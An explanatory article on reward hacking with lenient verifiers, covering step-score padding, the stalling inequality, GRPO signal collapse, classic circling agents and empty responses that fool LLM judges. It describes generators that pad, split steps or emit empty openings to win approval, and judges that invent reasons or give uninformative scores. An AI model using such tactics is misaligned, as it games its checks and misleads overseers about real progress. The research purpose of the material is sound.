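# Reward Hacking by Verifiers: How a Judge That Approves Everything Rewards Reasoning Without Progress

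## What is a judge that approves everything, and what counts as stalling?

Reward hacking by verifiers is a failure of AI systems in which a generator proposes work and a judge, or verifier, scores it. The generator is usually a language model, and its work may be a line of a proof, a change to a program or a finished answer. When a judge approves nearly everything, its approval is little evidence of quality, and the system can keep collecting approvals without getting closer to what its users wanted. Judges also supply the rewards in training, so a lax judge can make a model worse as well as a single piece of work.

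Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it make many attempts, giving each a number called a reward, and making the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Reward hacking means raising that number in ways that do not serve the goal. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines it as obtaining reward "without accomplishing the intended task".

### The loop

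Besides a generator and a judge, the loop needs a stopping rule, which ends the work when it succeeds, fails or runs out of budget. The judge can be a language model, a program or a person. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes programs that compare an answer with a key, programs that execute the work (by running code against tests, for example), and language models that read the work and give a verdict.

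*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale example of such a loop. Its models write 384 attempts at a proof. Language models then judge each attempt sixteen times, giving a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 each time, and the search accepts a proof only if all sixteen marks are 1. If no proof passes, the models revise up to sixteen of the best attempts using the judges' criticisms, and the cycle repeats for at most eight rounds. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold. Moshkov and colleagues note that "accepted" means only that a proof passed this internal test, not that it is correct.

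Judges also differ in what they score. An outcome reward is given once, based on whether the task was completed, while a step score rates a single step before the outcome is known. A model trained to give step scores is called a process reward model, or PRM. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, argues for PRMs on the grounds that a step score shows exactly where an argument goes wrong, while a check of the final answer gives full credit to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. In the paper's tests on competition mathematics, a PRM picked out correct solutions more often than a model trained on outcomes alone.

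### A problem in ten steps

In an invented example, the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 but not by 5. One solution runs as follows.

1. The answer is the sum of the multiples of 3, less the sum of the multiples of 15.
2. The largest multiple of 3 in the range is 99.
3. So there are 33 multiples of 3.
4. They are 3 times each of the numbers 1 to 33.
5. The numbers 1 to 33 add up to 561.
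6. So the multiples of 3 add up to 1,683.
7. There are six multiples of 15, from 15 to 90.
8. The numbers 1 to 6 add up to 21.
9. So the multiples of 15 add up to 315.
10. The answer is 1,683 − 315 = 1,368.

Suppose the judge checks only whether each step is valid and gives one point for each step it approves. This solution earns ten points. Now suppose that after step 3 the generator writes that 33 of the numbers up to 100 are multiples of 3, then that the 33rd multiple of 3 is 99, then that 99 is a multiple of 3 because 3 × 33 = 99, and then four more lines like these. Every line is true, so the judge approves them all, and this run also earns ten points even though it made no progress after step 3. An outcome reward would give the first run one point and the second zero, but the step scores give both the same total. If the stopping rule lets the second run continue, its total will exceed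 the first run's.

Stalling means producing further steps that do not raise the chance of completing the task. The definition is based on chance because a step can look unproductive and still help. Adding up a column again sometimes catches a mistake, and trying a method that fails may rule it out. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trained step judges for subjects beyond mathematics, counts a step as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as the approach is logical. A single step is therefore often hard to classify, but a long run of restatements is recognizable as stalling.

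### False acceptance, false rejection and J

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad work that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good work that it rejects. (Much of the literature says false positives and false negatives.) One number combines them:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, measures how well a judge tells good work from bad. A careful judge that accepts 90 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad has a false rejection rate of 0.10 and a false acceptance rate of 0.20, so J = 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.7. A judge that accepts 98 percent of both has J = 1 − 0.98 − 0.02 = 0. This is an approve-all judge, and the exact rate doesn't matter, since J is also 0 if it accepts 100 percent of both. A judge that rejects everything or decides by coin flip also has a J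 of 0. J ranges from 1 for a perfect judge to −1 for one that is always wrong (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*).

J is also the difference between the average rewards for good and bad work. Under the careful judge, good work earns 0.9 points on average and bad work 0.2, a gap of 0.7. Under the approve-all judge, both earn 0.98, so there is no gap. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so any reward that all of them receive cancels out and the model can learn only from the gap. Rad and colleagues show that without a gap, the model merely drifts.

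Plain accuracy hides this. If 90 out of 100 pieces of work are good, the approve-everything judge gets 90 verdicts right. The careful judge gets 81 of the good pieces and 8 of the bad ones right, 89 in all, so it scores slightly lower on a measure that many people would look at first.

Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a language-model judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, for a J of about 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones, for a J of about 0.90. Every such figure depends on first deciding what counts as good work, and Gupta and Joshi note that even "the final answer is correct" is a choice. The choice is harder for single steps, and it determines what counts as stalling.

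### Valid, useful and final steps

A step is valid if it contains no error. It is useful if it raises the chance of reaching the right result. It is final if it completes the task. In the example, the remark that 99 is a multiple of 3 is valid but neither useful nor final, step 5 is valid and useful, and step 10 is all three.

A reasoning step can be valid without being useful, and the reverse also happens. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that models sometimes reason badly and still guess the right answer. In one set of olympiad-level problems, 51.8 percent of correct answers had flawed reasoning behind them. They also describe two ways to define usefulness precisely. One is to ask whether the step belongs to a known correct solution. The other is to estimate the probability of success from that point on, in practice by having a model finish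 the problem many times and counting how often it succeeds. If the generator in the example would finish correctly 60 times in 100 from step 3, and still 60 times in 100 after seven restatements, the restatements added nothing.

Researchers noticed early that a step can be valid but useless. The people who labelled data for Lightman and colleagues marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step also moved towards the solution. In the first phase of that work, a solution could continue from a neutral step when no positive one was available. They report that solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences" of reasonable neutral steps that made "frustratingly slow progress", so they changed the procedure. They still counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, but this made little difference. Their judge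 found a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems that way, and for 77.4 percent when neutral steps counted as negative. This result offers limited reassurance, because the judge only chose among existing solutions and no generator was learning from its scores.

Later work scores neutral steps in different ways. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores. Its validity score adds the probability that a step is positive to the probability that it is neutral, so a restatement can get full marks, while a separate redundancy score measures the lack of progress. *PRISM* (2026), a method for searching among solutions, gives neutral steps half credit. A run with three correct steps and seven neutral ones would get 0.65, which is still high for so little progress. However, PRISM also judges the final answer separately, and step quality cannot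 override that verdict. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) subtracts a penalty for redundant steps that is half as large as the penalty for errors.

A judge that checks only validity can therefore be accurate and still reward stalling, because a true restatement is valid. The evidence comes from *PRMBench*, for which Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert flaws of a known type into correct solutions, then recorded which steps various judges accepted. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which came second overall among the 14 open process reward models they tested. J is calculated from the acceptance rates.

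| Flaw inserted | Good steps accepted | Flawed steps accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false statement | 95.2% | 39.5% | 0.56 |
| Circular reasoning | 96.1% | 83.7% | 0.12 |
| Redundant step | 98.0% | 96.5% | 0.015 |

This model judges false statements fairly well, but for practical purposes it is an approve-all judge of redundant steps. This is not unusual, since the average acceptance rates of the 14 models give a J of about 0.03 for redundancy. General-purpose models that Song and colleagues prompted to act as critics did better, and the best of them, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0, reached about 0.38. The models are from early 2025 or before and the flaws are artificial, so the exact values will have dated. The gap remains relevant because training a judge to find mistakes does not teach it to mark down a true but redundant sentence.

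### Two meanings of "reward hacking by verifiers"

Reward hacking usually refers to a generator that exploits a lax judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a clear case in mathematics. The researchers trained a generator against a small fine-tuned judge and periodically had GPT-4o, a stronger model, score the same kind of output. The two scores moved together for about 450 rounds of training, then the small judge's score pulled away from GPT-4o's. *VeriGate* (2026) reports the same pattern with a process reward model (PRM), which scores individual steps. When the PRM supplied the whole reward, its score climbed quickly while the share of correct final answers stayed almost flat.

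The phrase can also refer to a judge that games its own training objective. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade proofs. The judge had to list the faults in a proof and then give a mark, but its reward depended on how close the mark came to an expert's, not on the faults it listed. It could therefore earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right mark and inventing the reasons. Shao and colleagues added another model to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the mark. The average quality of the judge's analyses, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks were no less accurate.

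Inventing a fault is hardly lenient, but the two meanings can overlap. If most of the work in a judge's training set is good, the judge can match most of the labels by approving everything, and a generator trained against that judge can then exploit its leniency.

### The opposite failure: stopping too soon

A lax judge can make a loop run on, but it can also end one early with a false claim of success. When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate judge easily found flaws. One of the loops they ran stops when the generator gives itself a perfect score, so a false claim of this kind ends the work.

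Which failure occurs depends on what approval does. In the olympiad system of Moshkov and colleagues, approval ends the search, so a false acceptance leaves the system with an invalid proof and no further attempts, while a false rejection only takes more time. They therefore chose a strict panel that accepted a proof only if all sixteen judgments approved it. On a set of 300 mostly difficult proofs, the panel accepted 1.1 percent of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3 percent of the correct ones, for a J of only about 0.18. Eight judgments from a single, more permissive model would have had a J of about 0.46, but would have accepted 31.6 percent of the incorrect proofs. J weighs both mistakes equally, although false acceptances were much worse for this system. Even so, all sixteen judgments gave full marks to a proof that rested on an invalid symmetry argument and that an explicit counterexample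 refutes. When a judge scores single steps, a false acceptance adds a point to the total and lets the run continue.

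## How can approval alone make it pay to keep going?

When a judge approves every step, the score it gives depends only on the number of steps. Whether stalling yields more reward than finishing depends on the reward for each step, the reward for finishing and the maximum length of the run.

### The stalling inequality

Suppose the judge approves every step and each approved step pays an amount c. Finishing the task pays a bonus B and ends the episode, the usual term in reinforcement learning for one attempt from start to end. The generator could finish at step n, and the episode stops at step T in any case. A run that finishes at the first opportunity earns nc + B, while a run that never finishes earns Tc. Finishing beats stalling only if nc + B is greater than Tc, which means

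B > (T − n)c

The right-hand side is the pay that the generator gives up by finishing.

Let c = 0.1, B = 1, n = 8 and T = 50. Finishing at step 8 earns a bonus of 1, ten times the reward for a step, but gives up 42 further steps worth a total of 4.2.

| Run | Pay for steps | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Never finishes | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Stalls, then finishes at step 50 | 5.0 | 1 | 6.0 |

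The bonus would have to exceed 4.2 for finishing at step 8 to earn more than never finishing. If a developer raised the limit to 500 steps to give the generator more time, the bonus would have to exceed 49.2. The last row shows that a generator that is sure it can finish later does best by waiting until the final step. A larger bonus doesn't change this, because the generator loses nothing by waiting.

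The inequality also assumes that the generator's final answer will be right. If it is right only half the time, and a wrong answer also ends the episode, the expected bonus is B/2, so B must exceed 8.4 instead of 4.2. The incentive to stall is therefore stronger on harder problems.

A stricter judge weakens the incentive to pad, but in this example it would have to reject about three-quarters of the padding to remove that incentive. Suppose the judge approves all useful steps but only a share *a* of the padding. A run with seven useful steps and 43 steps of padding earns 0.7 + 4.3*a*, which is more than 1.8 whenever *a* is above about 0.26. The process reward model in the table from PRMBench accepted 96.5 percent of redundant steps, and at that rate the padded run would earn about 4.85.

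A generator can increase its reward even without padding. If it splits the same eight-step solution into 24 smaller, valid steps, its reward rises from 1.8 to 2.4 + 1 = 3.4.

### When later rewards count for less

Many training methods discount later rewards. For each step of delay they multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Take a generator that could finish at the current step, with no limit on the length of the episode. The current step pays c either way. Finishing adds B, while stalling forever adds γc + γ²c + γ³c and so on, which comes to γc/(1 − γ). So finishing wins only if

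B > γc/(1 − γ)

With c = 0.1, the bonus must exceed 0.9 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 9.9 when γ is 0.99. A bonus of 1 is enough only when γ is below about 0.91.

With discounting, a bonus large enough to make finishing immediately better than stalling forever also makes it better than stalling briefly and then finishing. Delaying the finish by one step replaces B with γ(c + B), which is smaller than B exactly when the inequality above holds.

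Heavy discounting also makes distant success count for almost nothing. With γ at 0.9, a bonus that arrives at step 8 counts for 48 percent of its value at the start of the episode, and one that arrives at step 50 counts for about 0.6 percent. On a long task, the generator therefore has very little incentive to finish, even though the inequality holds.

With no discounting (γ = 1) and no limit, no finite bonus is enough. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use a discount factor of 1 in their worked example of a step-scored mathematics solution. They point out that adding up step scores makes a solution's value depend on the number of steps as well as the scores, and they blame this summation for the reward hacking they saw in training.

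### One approval per answer carries no signal

The incentive disappears if the judge approves the answer once, as a whole, because every answer then earns the same amount regardless of length.

A reward that all the attempts share cancels out, and the arithmetic is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a widely used training method. It has the model write several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

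advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages within a group always add up to zero, so some answers can have a positive advantage only if others have a negative one. If all the rewards are equal, each one equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

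This happens often even with sound checkers, because a model may get an easy question right every time and a hard one wrong every time. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found this complete loss of signal in 28 to 45 percent of training batches. The loss curve and accuracy don't reveal it, since both look stable. Across 245 training configurations, the share of groups without a signal early in training explained 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. A judge that approved everything would leave every group without a signal.

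Several repairs exist, and all rely on the judge's verdicts being right. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe, drops groups in which all answers have the same reward. With a judge that approves everything, it would have no groups left. A method from He and colleagues instead adds made-up rewards to such a group, which shifts the average so that the real answers' rewards no longer equal it. If the judge approved all eight answers in every group, their formulas would give each answer an advantage of about +0.8. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed reference, so that every answer in an all-approved group gets +1. Reinforcing all the answers makes sense if they are correct, but if the judge approves everything, this reinforces whatever the model happened to write. The updates cancel out on average, because a model cannot make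 every possible answer more likely at once, but in any finite sample they move the model in an arbitrary direction.

If an approve-all judge accepts only 98 percent of answers, there is a 15 percent chance that it rejects at least one in a group of eight. If it rejects exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the other seven get about +0.4 each. The resulting update is large but unrelated to the quality of the answers.

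Rad and colleagues put this into an equation for p, the share of the model's answers that are bad:

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and p doesn't change on average. The equation describes an idealized model in which errors are random. Rad and colleagues tested it by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, deliberately flipping some of the rewards. As the equation predicts, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But the equation leaves out a difference between false acceptances and false rejections that matters for lenient judges. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison from these experiments in which two judges both had a J of 0.3. Training against the judge that mostly made false acceptances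 ended with a score of 14.6, compared with 16.0 for the one that mostly made false rejections and 20.8 for clean rewards.

Constant approval can therefore influence training only through the number of steps. Suppose GRPO compares four answers by their total reward, with the same numbers as earlier. Three finish at step 8 and get 1.8 each, and one stalls for all 50 steps and gets 5.0. The average is 2.6, so the stalled answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each finished one about −0.6. Training would make the stalled answer more likely and the finished ones less likely, even though the judge scored every step the same.

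Occasional accidental stalls are enough for the generator to learn to stall, because the stalled answer scores higher in the comparison than the finished ones. This depends on adding up the rewards for each step. If the method averaged them instead, the stalled answer would earn 0.1 per step and the finished ones 0.225, so training would favor finishing.

### Loops without training: "carry on" and "done"

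Many loops involve no training, so the judge's verdict only determines what the program does next. Nothing rewards the generator for stalling, but the loop can still keep running because of how it uses those verdicts.

A judge that approves everything never ends the loop if approval means "this step is fine, carry on". If approval means "the task is done", the same judge ends the loop after the first turn, whatever state the work is in. With this second meaning, a judge that never approves makes the loop endless.

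| Meaning of approval | Judge always approves | Judge never approves |
|---|---|---|
| "Carry on" | Runs until the budget ends | Gets stuck on the first step |
| "Done" | Stops at once, perhaps in false success | Runs until the budget ends |

J doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Imagine two judges that decide at random whether the task is done, one saying yes 98 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. Both have a J of zero. The first nearly always stops the loop after one turn. The second would take 50 turns on average and would exhaust a 20-turn budget in about two runs out of three. When the verdicts carry no information, how often the judge says yes determines how the loop fails.

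Current coding agents use loops that end when a judge approves the work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a goal and leave the agent to work towards it. After every turn, a small model, the judge, reads the goal and the conversation so far and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met or impossible. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the judge's stated reason as guidance. The judge cannot run commands or open files, so it can assess only what the agent has put into the conversation.

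A user can limit the loop by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal. However, the same judge decides whether the limit has been reached, based on the agent's progress reports in the conversation, so a judge that keeps wrongly returning "not yet met" could let the loop run past the limit too. Claude Code also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on the verdict: if the agent replies for several turns without using a tool, the program stops the loop and warns the user. This would catch an agent that only restates its position but, by this description, not one that runs the same useless command every turn.

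The Hermes agent has a similar command, and Nous Research's guide to it, *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, warns users about both errors. The judge may return "done" while work remains, which ends the loop too early, or "continue" after the work is complete, which keeps the loop running until it has used its turn budget (20 by default). Hermes also treats a judge failure, such as a network fault or a garbled reply, as "continue". A broken judge therefore has the same effect as one that never returns "done", and the guide calls the turn budget "the real backstop". Nous Research deliberately biases the judge against "done", much as Moshkov and colleagues chose a strict panel for their proofs. The guide gives no figures for how often either error occurs.

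### The bicycle, the boat and the robot arm

The incentive to keep going is older than language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Shaping means giving small rewards along the way so that the learner doesn't have to find the goal by chance. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it was rewarded for moving some 40 to 100 metres towards the goal, then rode the same distance back without penalty.

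Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides that quotes the bicycle passage, gives a simple example. The learner loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage it, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. With no limit on moves and no discounting of later rewards, the learner can repeat this until it has earned more than the goal is worth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to rewards that are not based on differences in a measure of progress.

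Unlike an approve-all judge, the bicycle's reward function never rewarded a move in the wrong direction. So even a judge that is perfectly accurate about single steps can let a learner gain reward by circling, if the learner can earn the same approval repeatedly and loses nothing in between.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet the agent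 scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

In terms of the inequality, each target gave a reward of c and the supply of targets never ran out, while the reward for finishing was too small to make up for leaving the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) also treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best available strategy from racing to circling. The agent's strategy earned more points than completing the course in the normal way, so the agent had not failed to learn the game.

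The closest match to a judge that approves everything comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one common form, a second program, called a discriminator, learns to tell the expert's moves from the learner's. It gives each move a score D between 0 and 1, with higher scores for moves that look more like the expert's, and the learner's reward grows with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a popular formula for this reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive. The learner gets no reward after an episode ends, so each extra step before then increases its total.

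The effect appears in a task with only three places: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A detour goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward move a reward close to zero because the expert never made it. The move from start to middle earns about 0.30 and the final move about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, because the detour collects the first reward twice. For the expert's route to be worth more, the first move would have to earn less than about 0.01. So the discriminator can correctly give the backward move almost no reward, and the learner will still prefer the detour.

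Kostrikov and colleagues then fixed an untrained discriminator so that it gave 0.5 to every move, and used it to train a learner on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose task rewards it for surviving longer. The learner had no demonstrations and no information about what it was doing well, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a program trained to copy the expert's moves directly. Constant approval had taught it to stay in the episode, which is a large part of the task in Hopper.

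The same reward formula failed when the task was to finish quickly. In two other experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations and a trained discriminator, the learner completely failed to reproduce the behaviour. These small simulated tasks cannot show how often a language model would discover the same strategy. They do show that constant approval rewards continuing, which helps when the goal is to last but hurts when it is to finish.

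When every reward is negative, the generator can have an incentive to quit early instead of stalling. Another common reward formula, log D, penalizes every move, and learners that use it tend to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. A judge that rejects everything can have the same effect. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the generator can give up after one step, finishing at step 8 gives a higher total reward than giving up only if the bonus for finishing exceeds 0.7.

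To remedy this, Kostrikov and colleagues had their discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of setting that reward to zero. The learned reward depends on whether the expert's episodes end there too. If that state gives a reward of r per step forever, finishing adds γr/(1 − γ) to the return. When r equals the reward for an ordinary step, this is exactly the break-even bonus from the discounted inequality, so finishing no longer reduces the learner's total reward. Adding this sum directly to the final reward was much less stable in practice, so they included the state after the end in the learner's episodes. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

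## Why do judges come to approve nearly everything?

Developers seldom intend to build a judge that approves everything. They usually start by prompting an ordinary language model to assess whether a piece of work is correct, and a judge made this way is already biased towards approval.

### Leniency in prompted judges

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, call this lean "agreeableness bias". Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and all fourteen then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, which let the researchers measure the two kinds of error separately. Most judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback, but they also accepted more than 75 percent of the invalid feedback, so J was around 0.2.

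Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all fourteen rejected 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. A rule that let any four judges veto an item rejected 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid items got past all fourteen judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

Jain and colleagues did better by estimating each judge's error rates from the human labels and correcting for them. With labelled feedback from five models, they could estimate what share of a sixth model's feedback was valid to within 1.2 percentage points. But this corrects only the average and doesn't show which approvals were wrong. That matters in a loop, because each step depends on a single approval.

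Judges may be lenient because they accept by default when they can't tell whether an answer is correct. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models a judge as reaching the right verdict with some probability and otherwise answering "correct" at a fixed rate. It estimated this default rate at 0.99 for Llama2-70B, 0.87 for Mistral-7B and 0.69 for GPT-4, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, which mostly rejected by default.

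Under that assumption, J is the probability that the judge works out the right verdict, because the default answer raises the acceptance of good and bad work equally. GPT-4's J is 0.87, so a judge that leans towards approval when it can't tell whether work is right can still be useful if this seldom happens. As the work gets harder, more of the judge's verdicts come from the default, and it gets closer to approving everything.

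There is some evidence that the missing ingredient is the ability to find the flaw. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, note that a model that can't find the error in its own solution often can when it also sees a correct one. It then only has to compare the two. (A judge that never receives the facts it needs is in a similar position, however capable it is.)

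Asking a judge for a score instead of a yes or no doesn't remove the leniency. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) describes a programming problem for which a model wrote sixteen solutions, four of them correct. When the model scored them one at a time, it gave twelve of them 10 out of 10, and the one it selected was too slow for large inputs. When it compared them in pairs, it selected a correct one. Singh and colleagues blame the lack of a common scale when solutions are scored in isolation. On one set of programming contests, selecting by pairs raised the share of problems solved from 66 to 73 percent for one model. However, a comparison shows only which solution is better, and deciding whether to stop a loop also requires judging whether that solution is good enough.

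### How high accuracy hides leniency

Lenient judges often pass testing because most people test judges by their accuracy. In the data from Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5 percent of the labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5 percent of the time. A judge that accepted 96 percent of the valid feedback and rejected 25 percent of the invalid feedback would have scored slightly lower, at 90.7 percent.

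Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show how misleading accuracy can be. It rejected 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback, the least of any judge. Its J was 0.37, well above the typical 0.2, but these rates give an accuracy of only about 81.5 percent, so a developer who picked the most accurate judge would have passed over the one that was best at catching invalid feedback.

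In general, if g is the share of good work in the test,

accuracy = g × (share of good work accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of bad work rejected)

A judge that approves everything accepts all the good work and rejects none of the bad, so its accuracy is g. The first section compared this judge with a careful one that accepts 90 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad. The table extends that comparison to tests with less good work.

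| Share of work that is good | Accuracy, approves everything | Accuracy, careful judge | Share of the careful judge's approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 82% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 33% |

The bottom row matters most for reasoning loops, because people tend to use them on hard problems, where most attempts fail. A judge that looked excellent on easy problems can be wrong nine times out of ten on hard ones without having changed. Even the careful judge's approvals are mostly wrong in that row, although its J is still 0.7.

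A simple correction is to average the two shares instead of weighting them by g. This figure, called balanced accuracy, equals (1 + J)/2, so it is 50 percent for any approve-all judge, whatever the mix of good and bad work.

### Empty answers that win approval

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many judges approve responses that contain no answer. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and a response, and only had to reply YES if the response matched the correct answer and NO otherwise. Four of the ten responses tested were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were openings such as "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages.

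The table shows how often general-purpose models accepted these responses across five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
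| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Qwen2.5-72B would have passed a test on ordinary responses, where it agreed closely with human graders, even though it approved two-thirds of the empty ones. Its Cohen's kappa on the ordinary responses was 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) J describes a judge only for the kind of work in the test, and training can push a generator towards other kinds.

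Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The 7B model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). When the researchers tried it on 5,000 new questions, 94 percent of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openings. The judge rated about 90 percent of the responses correct.

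Unlike the approve-all judge of the last section, which gives every answer the same reward and so gives the model nothing to learn from, this judge still rejected many wrong answers when the model made a real attempt. But it accepted an empty opening about nine times in ten, so the opening earned more reward than a real attempt at a hard question, and training reinforced it. The model's answers also became shorter, because the judge gave one reward per answer and extra steps earned nothing.

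Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models accept empty responses, such as a single colon, because they solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the correct answer they were given, ignoring the response. They tested this by removing the question from the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of the empty responses fell from 87.6 percent to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so the explanation is incomplete at best. It would fit the pattern across model sizes, though. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters rarely accepted empty responses and had good agreement on ordinary ones, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more of the empty ones.

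Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five tries was an unreliable defence. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall average from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent.

Training a judge on examples of the failure worked. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO. They added these to an existing set of 160,000 judged responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The new judge accepted 0.1 percent of the empty responses on average and 2.9 percent in the worst case, although none of the ten empty responses had been in its training data. It still agreed with human graders on ordinary responses, with a kappa of 0.90.

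The 20,000 added examples account for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, already averaged 1.1 percent. The additions mainly reduced its worst case, which had been 11.5 percent. They covered only the openings of solutions, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether phrases that usually come later, such as a remark about checking the result, could fool the new judge.

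### Judges that game their own training

Training can also produce a judge whose verdicts carry no information. The first section described how Shao and colleagues' judge could earn full reward for a correct mark backed by invented faults. Singh and colleagues met two other failures when they trained one model both to write programs and to judge them. The judge saw two programs at a time and gave each a score v, which the researchers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Test cases had already shown whether each program was correct (y = 1) or not (y = 0). A natural reward for the judge is

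reward = 1 − |v − y|, averaged over the two programs

With this reward, the judge learned to give everything a safe middle score of 0.5, which earns 0.5 whether the program is right or wrong. Guessing 0 or 1 earns the same on average but sometimes earns nothing, so choosing 0 or 1 has no advantage until the judge can tell good programs from bad. While it scores everything 0.5, the J-like gap between its scores for good and bad work is zero. Singh and colleagues fixed this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a guess of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average and a well-founded verdict earns more.

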